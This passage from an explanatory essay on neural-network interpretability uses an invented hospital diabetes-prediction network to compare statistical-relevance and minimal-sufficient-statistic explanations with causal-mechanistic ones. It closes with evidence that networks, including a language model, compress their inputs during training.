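# What understanding a trained neural network could give us: sufficient statistics compared with mechanistic explanation

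## What there is to explain in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets using examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Such networks translate languages, predict the shapes of proteins and read medical scans, but for most of them nobody can say in any detail how they arrive at their answers. Some researchers have tried to explain them by summarising what a network's internal states keep about the input and what they discard. Others look for the parts of the network that cause its output and how those parts work together. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about how much either kind of account explains.

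### Layers, weights and training

An invented case keeps the terms concrete. Suppose a hospital wants to predict from a patient's record whether the patient has diabetes. Each record consists of 300 yes-or-no entries: symptoms, earlier diagnoses, current drugs, whether blood sugar was high at the last visit, whether the doctor ordered a follow-up blood test. The network receives the record as a list x of 300 ones and zeros. Its first layer has 100 units. Each unit multiplies every entry by a number of its own, a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

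h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

Here W₁ stands for the layer's 30,000 weights, b₁ for its 100 constants, and h₁ for the 100 resulting numbers, called the layer's *activations*. A second layer of 20 units does the same with h₁, and a single last unit turns those 20 activations into a number between 0 and 1, which the hospital reads as the probability of diabetes. The network has 32,141 adjustable numbers in total, while large language models have billions.

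The weights start out random, so the output is worthless. The training program then feeds in records of patients whose diagnosis the hospital already has, and measures how far off the network is. A common measure (the *loss*, L) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. The program calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight w and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this procedure, called *gradient descent*, many thousands of times. The hospital keeps some records out of training, and the share of these that the network gets wrong is its *test error*. A low test error means that the network *generalizes*, at least to new patients who resemble the old ones, whereas a network can achieve a low error on the training records just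 by storing them.

Nobody decides what a given unit in a trained network should respond to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### Why reading every weight is not enough

The hospital can print all 32,141 numbers and recompute any patient's score exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to the position of a physicist who knows the fundamental particles perfectly and can move each atom at will. A doctor reading the printout still would not see what distinguishes high-scoring patients from the rest. It would also be impossible to write out a table of every input and its output, because 300 yes-or-no entries allow more than 10⁹⁰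 different records.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that trained networks are hard to understand because they are hard to compress. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and any small set leaves out much of what makes for good play. They argue that a network trained on a rich task is like Go, because most of its content comes from a world that is itself complicated. They think we understand how to train such a network far better than we understand the trained network, and they doubt that a short account of the trained network exists. They allow that someone may yet find an intermediate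 language in which to give one.

Researchers have found a short description of a trained network in at least one small case. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around as on a clock face. Researchers later worked out that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break the numbers into waves. But modular addition is a much tidier subject than diabetes, and this case doesn't show that a network for diagnosis would have a short description too.

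A short description doesn't necessarily explain a network either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no more enlightening. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing a machine that processes information: what it computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries out that algorithm. We can describe a neural network almost completely at the level of hardware and arithmetic, but we lack the algorithm and often a clear statement of what the network computes.

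### Four questions about one network

People who complain that networks are opaque may have quite different things in mind.

**Why do networks of this kind generalize?** With over 32,000 parameters and, say, 10,000 training records, the hospital's network has the capacity to memorise the records. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that image networks which generalize well can also fit training data with randomly shuffled labels, where they can learn only the individual examples. The capacity to memorise evidently does not prevent such networks from learning real patterns, and a theory has to explain what determines which they do. For the hospital, an answer might be a theorem that bounds the test error of any network of this size trained by gradient descent on records with certain regularities, without needing to mention blood sugar. A philosophy project at the University of Bern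 distinguishes the lack of a "theory of deep learning" from the models' lack of "interpretability", which means that humans do not understand how the models achieve their goals.

**Why did this network give this output?** A patient with a score of 0.8 wants to know the reason. Attribution methods rate each entry in the patient's record by its influence on the score, for instance by the slope of the score with respect to that entry. They might show that the follow-up blood test counted most, and that changing its entry from yes to no would lower the score to 0.4. The doctor ordered that test because she already suspected diabetes, so she learns that the score partly reflects her own suspicion. But in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that attribution shows which inputs matter but not how the network processes them. Different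 methods can also give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some are insensitive to the model's parameters, although an explanation of the model should depend on them. Another patient may also get the same score for a different reason.

**How does the network compute its answers?** Here the answer has to cover a whole class of patients and name the steps in between. It might run like this: one group of first-layer units responds to signs that a doctor was worried (tests, referrals, frequent visits), another group to signs of disturbed metabolism, and the second layer leans on the doctor's worry whenever the metabolic signs are missing. Behaviour cannot settle whether such a story is true. Two models with identical outputs, Barez and colleagues note, may rest on radically different computations, one on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. Two diagnostic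 networks could agree on every test record and come apart once a second hospital, where doctors order fewer tests, adopts them. (If they agreed on every possible record, the difference would show only when someone looked inside the networks or changed something there.)

**What can the network teach us about the world?** A medical researcher is interested in the network mainly for what it can teach them about diabetes. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that a system which outperforms human-made tools in some science represents something about the world that we do not yet know, and they ask what we could learn about disease from a system that reads scans better than any human. In the hospital's case, we might learn that people on a certain drug develop diabetes more often than others with the same weight and blood sugar. Researchers could get such a claim from studying the network, but the network's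 accuracy would not show that the claim is true. For example, the follow-up test also improves the predictions, even though a blood test does not cause diabetes. Philosophers disagree about how well we must understand the network before we can learn from it in this way.

### Representations and ways of examining them

In the loose sense used in engineering, a *representation* is the pattern of activations in a layer when the network processes an input. For a single patient, the second layer produces 20 numbers, which are her representation at that layer. Philosophers mostly mean something stricter, an internal state whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting a proposal by Harding, give three conditions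 for activations to represent a property in the strict sense. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and misrepresentation must be possible, meaning that inserting the pattern while the network processes an input that lacks the property should be able to make the network treat the input as having it. The loose sense has the advantage of leaving open whether the network uses a given pattern.

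A *statistic* is any function of the data. "High blood sugar, yes or no" is a statistic of a patient's record. It sorts the 10⁹⁰ or so possible records into two groups by blood sugar alone. A layer's representation is also a statistic, because the record determines it. Two patients with the same 20 activations in the second layer receive the same score, however much their records differ.

How much a statistic tells us about the diagnosis is a matter of *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

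I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂( p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) )

The sum runs over all combinations of values of the two variables. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have diabetes, and that 40 of those 50 have high blood sugar, compared with 10 of the 50 without diabetes. At first, our uncertainty about a patient's diagnosis is one bit. Once we know whether the patient has high blood sugar, the chance of diabetes is either 80% or 20%, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is the difference, 0.28 bits. It would be 0 for a statistic unrelated to the disease and 1 bit for a statistic that always determined the diagnosis. The formula gives the same value if X and Y are swapped, so we cannot distinguish cause from effect using mutual information alone.

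For real networks, researchers often use a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some property from a representation. Suppose the records don't mention smoking, but the hospital has asked some patients about it. If a probe can tell smokers from non-smokers by the 20 activations of the second layer, even among patients it wasn't trained on, those activations contain information about smoking. They may contain it only because smokers have more bronchitis, which is in the records, and the second layer retains some information about bronchitis. As Barez and colleagues put it, an ordinary probe can identify only what information is decodable.

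Researchers can go further with an *intervention*, setting an internal activation to a chosen value and observing how the output changes. For example, they might shift a smoker's 20 activations until the probe classifies the patient as a non-smoker, then have the last unit recompute the score. If the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the shifted pattern affects the output. If the score stays the same, what the probe detected plays no part in this patient's score. Barez and colleagues count work as *mechanistic interpretability* only if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening. Probing can qualify if researchers use what the probe found to intervene on the network.

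### Predicting, explaining, understanding

Suppose the diagnostic network is right about 95% of new patients. Doctors then have a reason to rely on it, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi would class this with reasons to trust an oracle with a good track record, because the prediction comes with no account of why it should be true. An explanation answers a particular why-question. The doctor's order for a follow-up test helps explain why the network gave a score of 0.8, but not why the patient has diabetes.

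Philosophers disagree about what an explanation must contain. In Wesley Salmon's statistical relevance account, a factor X helps to explain an outcome Y when it changes the outcome's probability, P(Y|X) ≠ P(Y). Causal-mechanistic accounts require tracing the process that produces the outcome. The blood test result is relevant to diabetes by Salmon's standard, but it doesn't explain the disease by the causal-mechanistic one because it isn't part of the process that causes it.

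A person has *explanatory understanding*, or understanding why, when they grasp an accurate explanation. It comes in degrees, which the philosopher Kareem Khalifa measures by how close someone's grasp comes to knowledge of the explanation. Henk de Regt requires a theory that is intelligible to the person using it. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* adds further conditions, including that people feel committed to the explanation and can use it, and concludes that these hold only in weakened senses for deep networks. Philosophers also recognise a weaker kind of understanding, *objectual understanding*, which is knowing a subject and the connections within it, even if those connections are only statistical. For example, a botanist who has mastered the classification of grasses has some objectual understanding of them without having explained anything.

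Interpretability researchers tend to set a more practical standard. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. The definition needs to mention mechanisms because an exact copy of the hospital's network would predict all its scores without helping the doctors understand them.

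There are three competing views of what an explanation of a trained network should look like. On the statistical view, we explain a network by showing which differences between inputs matter for predicting the target. The ideal is a minimal sufficient statistic, a summary of the input that keeps only what helps predict the target. *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (Räz, 2022) develops this view from Salmon's account of explanation. On the information-bottleneck view, which goes back to Naftali Tishby and his colleagues, training pushes a network towards representations that share as little information as possible with the input and as much as possible with the target, and this trade-off explains why the network succeeds on new data. On the causal-mechanistic view, an explanation identifies the network's parts, what each does and how together they produce the behaviour,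 and it has to hold up under intervention. The strictest version requires causal abstraction, in which interventions on a simple algorithm have effects that match those of corresponding interventions on the network.

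## Explaining by minimal sufficient statistics

The statistical view grew out of a dispute with the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that we explain an event by giving an argument that shows we should have expected it. In one of his examples, he explains John Jones's quick recovery from a streptococcus infection by noting that Jones took penicillin, which clears up almost all such infections quickly. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, answered with arguments of the same form that explain nothing. In one, Jones takes vitamin C for a cold and recovers within a week, as nearly everyone who takes it does, but nearly everyone who doesn't take it also recovers within a week. Even an argument from a law without exceptions can fail to explain. If Jones has been taking his wife's birth control pills, and no man who takes them gets pregnant, then we should have expected that Jones would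 not get pregnant, but the pills don't explain why he didn't.

### Factors that make a difference

In the bad explanations, the cited fact makes no difference to the probability of the outcome. Salmon built his account on whether a fact changes that probability. Suppose we ask why a member of some class A (the hospital's patients) has the property B (diabetes). A factor C is *statistically relevant* to B within A if it changes the probability of B among the members of A. Salmon calls a class *homogeneous* for B if no relevant factor is left, so every way of dividing the class produces subgroups with the same probability of B. He excludes divisions that rely on knowing the outcome, because otherwise "patients who have diabetes" would count as a factor, and no group that included patients with and without diabetes could be homogeneous.

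A *homogeneous partition* divides A into non-overlapping homogeneous cells, no two of which have the same probability of B. Requiring homogeneous cells ensures that the partition includes every distinction relevant to B, and requiring different probabilities excludes irrelevant ones, such as eye colour in a forecast of whether someone will live another ten years. Salmon objects to irrelevant distinctions partly because they leave fewer cases in each cell from which to estimate a probability. They can also make other cells inhomogeneous. Suppose someone casts a spell on some table salt, then explains why it dissolves by dividing all substances into hexed salt and everything else. The second cell contains ordinary salt, which always dissolves, together with sand and gold, which never do.

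The explanation for a particular patient then has three parts: the probability of diabetes among all the hospital's patients, the homogeneous partition with the probability of diabetes in each cell, and this patient's cell. Someone who has all three knows every factor relevant to whether a patient has diabetes and what odds to accept in a bet about any patient. Salmon asks what more anyone could want from an explanation.

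For Salmon, an explanation doesn't have to make the outcome probable. Paresis, a late complication of syphilis, occurs only in people whose syphilis went untreated, and in few of them. Hempel's standard requires an explanation to show that the outcome was to be expected, so it rules out explaining why one of these people has paresis. Salmon thinks the untreated syphilis does explain it, because it moves the patient from a group with a very low probability of paresis to one with a considerably higher probability. He allows that medicine may one day find a further factor that separates those who develop paresis from those who don't. In other cases he thinks no further factor exists. According to current physics, for example, a uranium-238 atom that decays in a given minute does not differ in any relevant way from one that doesn't.

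### Summaries that lose nothing

In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher asked how far one can reduce a set of data without losing information about an unknown quantity. If someone tosses a bent coin 1,000 times to estimate how often it lands heads, they only need to record the number of heads, because the order of the results gives no further information about the coin.

In the hospital's case the unknown is the diagnosis Y and the data are the patient's record X. A statistic T is *sufficient* for Y if someone who knows T could not improve their prediction of Y by reading the rest of the record. Formally, Y is independent of X once we know T:

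P(Y | X, T) = P(Y | T)

We can also put this in terms of mutual information. A sufficient statistic keeps all the bits that the record contains about the diagnosis:

I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)

No statistic can keep more than that, because processing a record cannot add information about the patient.

The complete record is a sufficient statistic, but not a helpful one. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if we can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. It therefore distinguishes between two records only if every other sufficient statistic does too, and it has the lowest mutual information with the record, I(X;T), of any sufficient statistic.

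### Why the two ideas coincide

Any statistic defines a partition by grouping records with the same value into one cell, and we can turn any partition into a statistic by numbering its cells. Räz proves that a partition is homogeneous exactly when the corresponding statistic is minimal sufficient.

Start with a homogeneous partition, and let T(x) be the number of the cell that contains record x. All the records in a cell have the same probability of diabetes, so knowing the cell is as good as knowing the record, and T is sufficient. To see that T is also minimal, take any other sufficient statistic S and two records x and x′ to which S gives the same value. Because S is sufficient,

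P(Y | x) = P(Y | S(x)) = P(Y | S(x′)) = P(Y | x′)

In a homogeneous partition, two records with the same probability lie in the same cell. So x and x′ also have the same value of T, and anyone who knows S can work out T.

For the other direction, let T be a minimal sufficient statistic. Because T is sufficient, all records with the same value of T have the same probability of diabetes, and no entry in the record can divide them in a relevant way. Now suppose two values of T corresponded to the same probability. Merging them would give a statistic T′ that is still sufficient, because the merger only mixes records with equal probabilities. But we could not recover T from T′, and a minimal statistic must be recoverable from every sufficient one. So no two cells share a probability, and the partition is homogeneous.

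The proof covers only divisions by recorded factors. In Salmon's strict sense, a class is homogeneous only if no factor, known or unknown, divides it. A minimal sufficient statistic of the hospital's 300 entries may put smokers and non-smokers with different risks into the same cell, since the records don't include smoking. Salmon calls a class *epistemically homogeneous* when we suspect that some factor would divide it but don't know which. An explanation that rests on a network's inputs can establish at most this weaker kind of homogeneity.

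An example shows what the statistic keeps and what it discards. Suppose the records contain only two entries, high blood sugar and bronchitis, and the four possible combinations are equally common. The probability of diabetes is 0.9 for both groups with high blood sugar and 0.2 for both groups without it. Identifying a patient's combination takes 2 bits. Across all patients the probability of diabetes is 0.55, which leaves 0.9928 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis. Within the groups, the uncertainty is 0.4690 bits at a probability of 0.9 and 0.7219 bits at 0.2, or 0.5955 on average. The record therefore contains 0.3973 bits about the diagnosis. We can group the patients in several ways:

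| Grouping | Bits kept about the record | Bits kept about the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations separate | 2 | 0.397 |
| By blood sugar, and by bronchitis only if blood sugar is high | 1.5 | 0.397 |
| By blood sugar | 1 | 0.397 |
| By bronchitis | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone together | 0 | 0 |

The top three groupings are sufficient, and grouping by blood sugar alone is minimal. It discards half of the information in the record without making the prediction worse. Salmon measured what a partition achieves by four times the variance of the cell probabilities. This measure ranges from 0 for a homogeneous class to 1 for an even mixture of two-headed and two-tailed coins. For these patients it is 4 × 0.35² = 0.49 before we divide them, and 0 within each cell afterwards.

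### An identity that physicists had noticed

Räz says that the philosophical literature had missed the link between Salmon's model and statistics, but the link was already in print elsewhere. In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) stated that Salmon's partition is the minimal sufficient one, and remarked that nobody seemed to have noted its connection to sufficient statistics. They left the proofs for another publication. The two physicists had been studying *causal states*, which group together all past histories of a process that lead to the same predictions about its future. In *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, a review he posted in 2022, Shalizi recalls opening a later book of Salmon's in May 1998 and finding his own construction in other words. He calls it a nasty shock, and says it alerted him to a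 long history of people rediscovering the same ideas. Räz gave philosophers a proof that the two partitions are identical and applied the result to neural networks.

The application runs through the information bottleneck. In symbols, the method looks for a representation T that minimizes

I(T;X) − β·I(T;Y)

where β is a number that sets how much prediction matters compared with brevity. Shalizi and Crutchfield showed that as β grows without limit, the solution becomes the minimal sufficient partition. For any finite β, the method will give up as much as 1/β bits of prediction to save one bit of description.

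This matters as soon as the probabilities differ slightly. Suppose the risk is 0.91 for patients with high blood sugar and bronchitis, and 0.89 for those with high blood sugar alone. The minimal sufficient statistic must now keep the two groups separate, which takes an extra half a bit. Merging them would lose only 0.0004 bits about the diagnosis. At β = 100, the bottleneck would merge them even if the loss were ten times as large. Shalizi and Crutchfield call both the form of this trade-off and the choice of β ad hoc. They recommend the bottleneck for practical compression, and the exact partition for representing the causal structure of a natural process.

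Räz argues that if training leads networks to solve this problem, a layer's representation approximates a minimal sufficient statistic, and we can explain the network by what that statistic keeps and discards. For the patients in the table, the second layer of the hospital's network would then keep blood sugar and discard bronchitis, and a probe on that layer would detect bronchitis no better than chance. Researchers dispute whether real networks discard information this way, which is an empirical question.

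### One explanation for opposite outcomes

In the table's example, one in ten patients with high blood sugar does not have diabetes. The statistical explanation for that patient is exactly the same as for the nine who do. Most people would expect an explanation of why something happened to rule out the opposite outcome, or at least count against it.

Salmon accepted that an explanation can lower the probability of the event it explains. He imagines a game with two crooked pennies that the players use equally often. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other lands tails 90% of the time, so before we know which penny is in play, the probability of heads is 0.5. Suppose the penny that favours tails comes up heads. Explaining the result by saying which penny was used lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.1, but Salmon holds that this is still a genuine explanation. Improbable things happen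 at a definite rate, and if the class of tosses is homogeneous, there is nothing more to know about why this toss came up heads.

Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, denies that anyone explains a single outcome by giving its probability, whether high or low. A physicist can use quantum mechanics to derive the probability that a particle gets through a barrier, and can say how that probability would change with a different barrier or a faster particle. This explains the probability but not why this particle got through, because we can't truly say that it would not have got through if the probability had been different. Woodward therefore reads the case of paresis differently. Untreated syphilis explains Jones's paresis because he would not have developed it otherwise, and the low probability is not part of the explanation.

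Räz calls his notion of statistical explanation general. It concerns the overall relation between inputs and outcomes, so it doesn't get the one patient in ten wrong. Woodward would not accept this reply for frequencies. On his view, a probability doesn't explain why most of a batch of radium atoms have decayed either, since the theory only makes that result probable. But he does think that theories explain probabilities, so a partition of the patients is at least the right kind of answer to why one group should get a score of 0.9 and another 0.2. Woodward would then want to know what the probability depends on, for instance whether a patient's risk would fall if a doctor lowered her blood sugar, which the partition doesn't show.

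### Barometers and storms

Salmon discusses this problem through an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven. When the barometer in someone's house drops suddenly, a storm is more likely, so the drop is statistically relevant to the storm. But it doesn't cause the storm, and according to Scriven it doesn't explain it. Salmon replies that we should add the air pressure to the factors. Once we know that the pressure has dropped across the region, the needle tells us nothing more:

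P(storm | pressure drop, needle drop) = P(storm | pressure drop) ≠ P(storm | needle drop)

Salmon says that the pressure *screens off* the needle from the storm, but the needle does not screen off the pressure, because barometers can malfunction or be tampered with. If we consider both, a homogeneous partition will divide days by pressure and ignore the needle. He concludes that statistical relevance alone can handle such cases, and that a symptom has some explanatory value only while we don't know that it is a symptom.

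This works only if someone has measured the pressure. If a network received only barometer readings, the minimal sufficient statistic of its input would be the position of the needle. Even with complete measurements, we can't tell from the probabilities what causes what. The equation above could also hold if falling needles lowered the air pressure and the low pressure then caused storms. We can rule that out only because we already know how barometers work.

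Räz acknowledges this limit in his account by calling statistical explanation "subcausal", meaning that statistical relations lie one level below causal ones. Different causal structures can produce the same pattern of statistical relevance, so knowing the pattern narrows down the causes without identifying them.

Shalizi describes a way to put causes back into the partition. Salmon was well aware of the difference between finding a factor present and making it present, but his formalism has no means of expressing it. We can instead put two inputs in the same cell if the outcome is equally probable when someone *sets* X to either value:

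P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | do(X = x′))

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt have worked out this causal version, and Shalizi reports that its partition is usually a coarser version of the statistical one. In the hospital example, the statistical partition separates patients by whether the follow-up blood test was ordered, but the causal one doesn't, because ordering the test for everybody would not give anybody diabetes. To find the causal partition, the hospital would need experiments or prior knowledge about causes, which its training records don't provide.

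This difficulty doesn't arise for the network's own score, which depends only on the record. Anyone can change an entry and recompute the score, so grouping records by the scores we observe gives the same partition as grouping them by the scores they would get if someone set the entries by hand. The objection about causes therefore applies to what we may conclude about diabetes. The partition correctly describes how the network's output causally depends on its input, though it leaves out everything that happens between the two.

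### Betting and explaining

In a paper that Salmon reprinted in his 1971 book, the psychologist James Greeno proposed measuring the strength of a statistical explanation by the mutual information I(X;Y). In 1987 Woodward argued in *On an Information-Theoretic Model of Explanation* that this measure depends on the wrong things, including how common each input is. In the table's example, half of all patients had high blood sugar. If only 1% had it, with the same risks of 0.9 and 0.2, the mutual information would drop from 0.397 bits to 0.016, even though what we know about the risk in each group would be the same.

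Woodward also objected that the measure depends on how large the probabilities are. An example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose paper appears in the same book, illustrates the problem. Someone asks why ten coin tosses came out in a particular sequence, and the answer is that the coin was fair and the tosses independent. Shalizi points out that Greeno would have to give this explanation a strength of zero and admit that no stronger one is possible.

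These criticisms don't undermine Salmon's partition, because its cells depend only on the probability of the outcome for each input, not on how rare the input is. The criticisms apply more to the information bottleneck, which compares representations by counting bits. If 1% of patients have high blood sugar, a representation that groups them with everyone else loses only 0.016 bits about the diagnosis, even though their risk is more than four times as high. A network that approximated the bottleneck solution could therefore discard a distinction that matters a great deal for a small group of patients.

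Woodward's 1987 objection goes beyond the choice of measure. Knowing the probability in each cell gives someone good grounds for betting, but on Woodward's view it does not yet give them an explanation. Räz, a pluralist, replies that there are several legitimate kinds of explanation and that a statistical explanation need not do what a causal one does. This reply has some force for neural networks in particular. The hospital's network only outputs odds, and a doctor who learns which differences between patients affect those odds has learned something about the network that she could not learn from the score alone, though she still hasn't learned why those differences matter.

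Räz compares statistical explanations to what the philosopher Christopher Pincock calls *abstract explanations*. Pincock's main example is soap films, which meet only at certain angles. Mathematicians explain these angles by proving facts about surfaces of minimal area, which are abstract objects that have no causal contact with soap films. A minimal sufficient statistic is also a mathematical object, and we derive it from a probability distribution without mentioning any unit or weight. But the explanation of soap films also relies on the physical fact that films approximately minimize their area. The corresponding fact about networks would be that their layers approximate minimal sufficient statistics, and the evidence for this is much weaker.

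Critics can also object that a summary of bad data is itself bad. Suppose the hospital's doctors rarely test young patients and so miss many cases of diabetes among them. In the records, being young will then appear to protect people more than it really does, and a minimal sufficient statistic will preserve the error. This is a serious problem for learning about diabetes from the statistic, but less of one for explaining the network, which learned from the same records and probably made the same mistake. Räz's account is consistent with both points, because a statistic is always sufficient relative to a particular joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and its sufficiency doesn't show whether that distribution is the true one among patients.

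### Salmon's turn to causes

In 1971 Salmon thought that an account of explanation based on statistical relevance would largely capture the role of causes without treating them separately. He argued that a causal explanation is better than one by symptoms because it provides a more homogeneous class. By 1984 he no longer believed that statistical relevance explains anything on its own. He now held that scientists first establish which factors are statistically relevant, then explain those relations by the causal processes that connect events and the interactions between those processes.

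Salmon did not regard the relevance model as simply a mistake. In a later survey, he used a distinction drawn by Alberto Coffa to separate it from Hempel's account. Hempel's probabilities measure how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, whereas the relevance model uses objective probabilities, which in Salmon's version are relative frequencies. The risk of 0.9 in the hospital example is how often such patients have diabetes, not how confident a doctor should be.

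Explanations that cite causal processes also need something like statistical relevance. Christopher Hitchcock argued in his dissertation, *Probabilistic Causation in Scientific Explanation* (1993), that an explanation must describe how causes are relevant, for instance whether they promote or inhibit an effect, as well as the network of processes and interactions. When John Jones swallows a birth control pill, the hormones enter his blood and act on his body, but this causal process has nothing to do with why he isn't pregnant. Someone who traced every step of a neural network's computation could make the same kind of mistake by including steps that make no difference to the output.

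### How small a sufficient statistic can be

Even people who would be content with a statistical explanation may find that no short one exists. The number of heads summarizes a thousand tosses as well as it summarizes a million. For measurements that follow a bell curve, the average and the spread are enough, however many measurements there are. In the 1930s Edwin Pitman, Bernard Koopman and Georges Darmois showed how unusual this is. They considered independent observations from a distribution with an unknown parameter θ, where θ doesn't affect which values are possible. Under some smoothness conditions, a sufficient statistic can stay the same size as the data grow only if the distribution belongs to an *exponential family*, which means that we can write it as

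p(x | θ) = h(x) · exp( η(θ)·T(x) − A(θ) )

Here T(x) is a short list of numbers of fixed length, and adding up these lists over all observations gives a sufficient statistic. The functions h, η and A differ from family to family. Coin tosses and bell curves have this form, but the Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve with much more frequent extreme values, does not. To estimate its centre without losing information, a statistician has to keep every observation and can discard only their order. Outside the exponential family, a sufficient statistic is rarely much smaller than the data.

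The theorem is about estimating a parameter from many observations, which is not the hospital's task. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a single number is always sufficient, the probability of diabetes given the record. It is even minimal, since two records belong in the same cell exactly when their probabilities are equal. But it is a disappointing explanation. If the network were perfectly accurate, its score would already be this number, and telling a doctor that her patient belongs to the cell with probability 0.9 would only repeat the score. She learns something when someone describes the cell in other words, for example as all the patients with high blood sugar. Räz's theorem guarantees that the cells exist, but not that they have a description short enough for her to use.

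There may also be too many cells for a person to understand. The table's example had only two because the probabilities were exactly equal within each pair of groups. Among more than 10⁹⁰ possible records, exact ties could be rare, and the minimal sufficient partition might then have almost as many cells as there are records. To make the grouping understandable, someone would then have to merge records with close but unequal probabilities and decide how much predictive accuracy to give up.

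## Whether networks compress their input, and whether that explains generalization

The information bottleneck method uses a single number, β, to set how much accuracy to give up for a simpler grouping. Tishby and his colleagues proposed the method in 1999, and in 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that deep networks solve the same problem as they learn.

### A price for every bit

A minimal sufficient statistic must keep all the information the input X has about the outcome Y. The information bottleneck relaxes this condition by choosing a representation T that minimizes I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y), so one extra bit about Y offsets β extra bits about X.

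Suppose the hospital sorts its patients by blood sugar and weight into four equally common groups, whose risks of diabetes are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Because the risks differ, the minimal sufficient statistic keeps all four groups separate. Recording a patient's group takes 2 bits, which contain 0.405 bits about the diagnosis. If the hospital ignores weight, the four groups merge into two, with risks of 0.85 and 0.15. It then records one bit less about each patient and loses only 0.014 of the 0.405 bits about the diagnosis. Merging lowers the objective by 1 and raises it by 0.014β, so keeping all four groups is better only if β is above about 70.

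| Risks in the cells | Bits about the patient, I(X;T) | Bits about the diagnosis, I(T;Y) | Best choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 2 | 0.405 | β is above 70 |
| 0.85, 0.15 | 1 | 0.390 | β is between 2.6 and 70 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | β is below 2.6 |

The table includes only groupings that put each patient in one definite cell. The full method can also assign patients to cells at random, so its solutions can change more gradually.

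The example also shows why a large β gives the minimal sufficient statistic. No grouping of these patients can reduce the information kept about the patient by more than 2 bits, so once β is large enough, even a tiny loss of information about the diagnosis outweighs any possible reduction. The best grouping must therefore be sufficient. All sufficient groupings contain the same 0.405 bits about the diagnosis, so the best one is the one that keeps the least information about the patient.

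The usual loss function for training an ordinary network rewards only predicting Y. It has no I(X;T) term, and nobody chooses a β. Tishby and Zaslavsky's claim was therefore about a side effect of training, and it needs evidence from real networks.

### Fitting first, forgetting later

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported such evidence in 2017. They trained small, fully connected networks with up to seven layers on a simple two-class task, as Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi summarize in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The units applied tanh, an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into bins and recorded only which bin each unit's activation fell into. They treated each combination of bins across a layer as a separate value of T and counted how often it occurred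 with each input and each label.

They repeated this throughout training and found two phases. In the fitting phase, I(T;Y) rose as the layers gained information about the labels. I(X;T) then fell during a longer compression phase, which began around when the training error stopped improving. They attributed the compression to gradient descent and argued that it helps explain why deep networks generalize.

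The hospital's network shows why compression might help generalization. In the training records, bronchitis could by chance be slightly more common among patients with diabetes. A network that keeps bronchitis in its second layer can use this coincidence to score the training patients more accurately, but it will then score new patients less accurately. If later training removes bronchitis from the layer, the score can no longer depend on it.

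### The same two phases in a language model

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) found both phases in a far larger network, OLMo2 7B. This is an open language model with seven billion parameters, and its developers published copies from many stages of its training. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 web texts through the copies and estimated how much information the activations contained about the token the model was reading, I(X;T), and about the text that followed, I(T;Y).

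Binning every unit separately would take far too much memory in a model of this size. They instead treat a layer's activations at each token as an arrow, ignore its length, and measure how closely it points towards each of 100 random directions. Each arrow is thus spread over the 100 directions, with most of its weight on the closest ones. Averaging over all tokens gives a distribution with entropy H(T). They then do the same for each token separately and calculate

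I(X;T) = H(T) − Σ p(x)·H(T | X = x)

If the arrows for "sugar" all point in similar directions, while arrows in general point in all directions, knowing an arrow's direction helps a lot in judging whether the model is reading "sugar".

Early in training, the information about the following text rose. As the model's loss began to level off, the information about the current token fell, while the information about the following text stayed about the same. This slow compression took up most of the training. Conklin and colleagues saw the same two phases with two other collections of text, and with 50 random directions instead of 100.

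To compare models, they divide the two quantities:

optimality = I(T;Y) / I(X;T)

At a ratio of 1, all the information a model keeps about its input is also information about the target. Across 47 openly available models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. Information about the current token, taken by itself, correlated with performance at −0.38, so the better models tended to keep less of it. Information about the following text, taken by itself, did not correlate significantly with performance.

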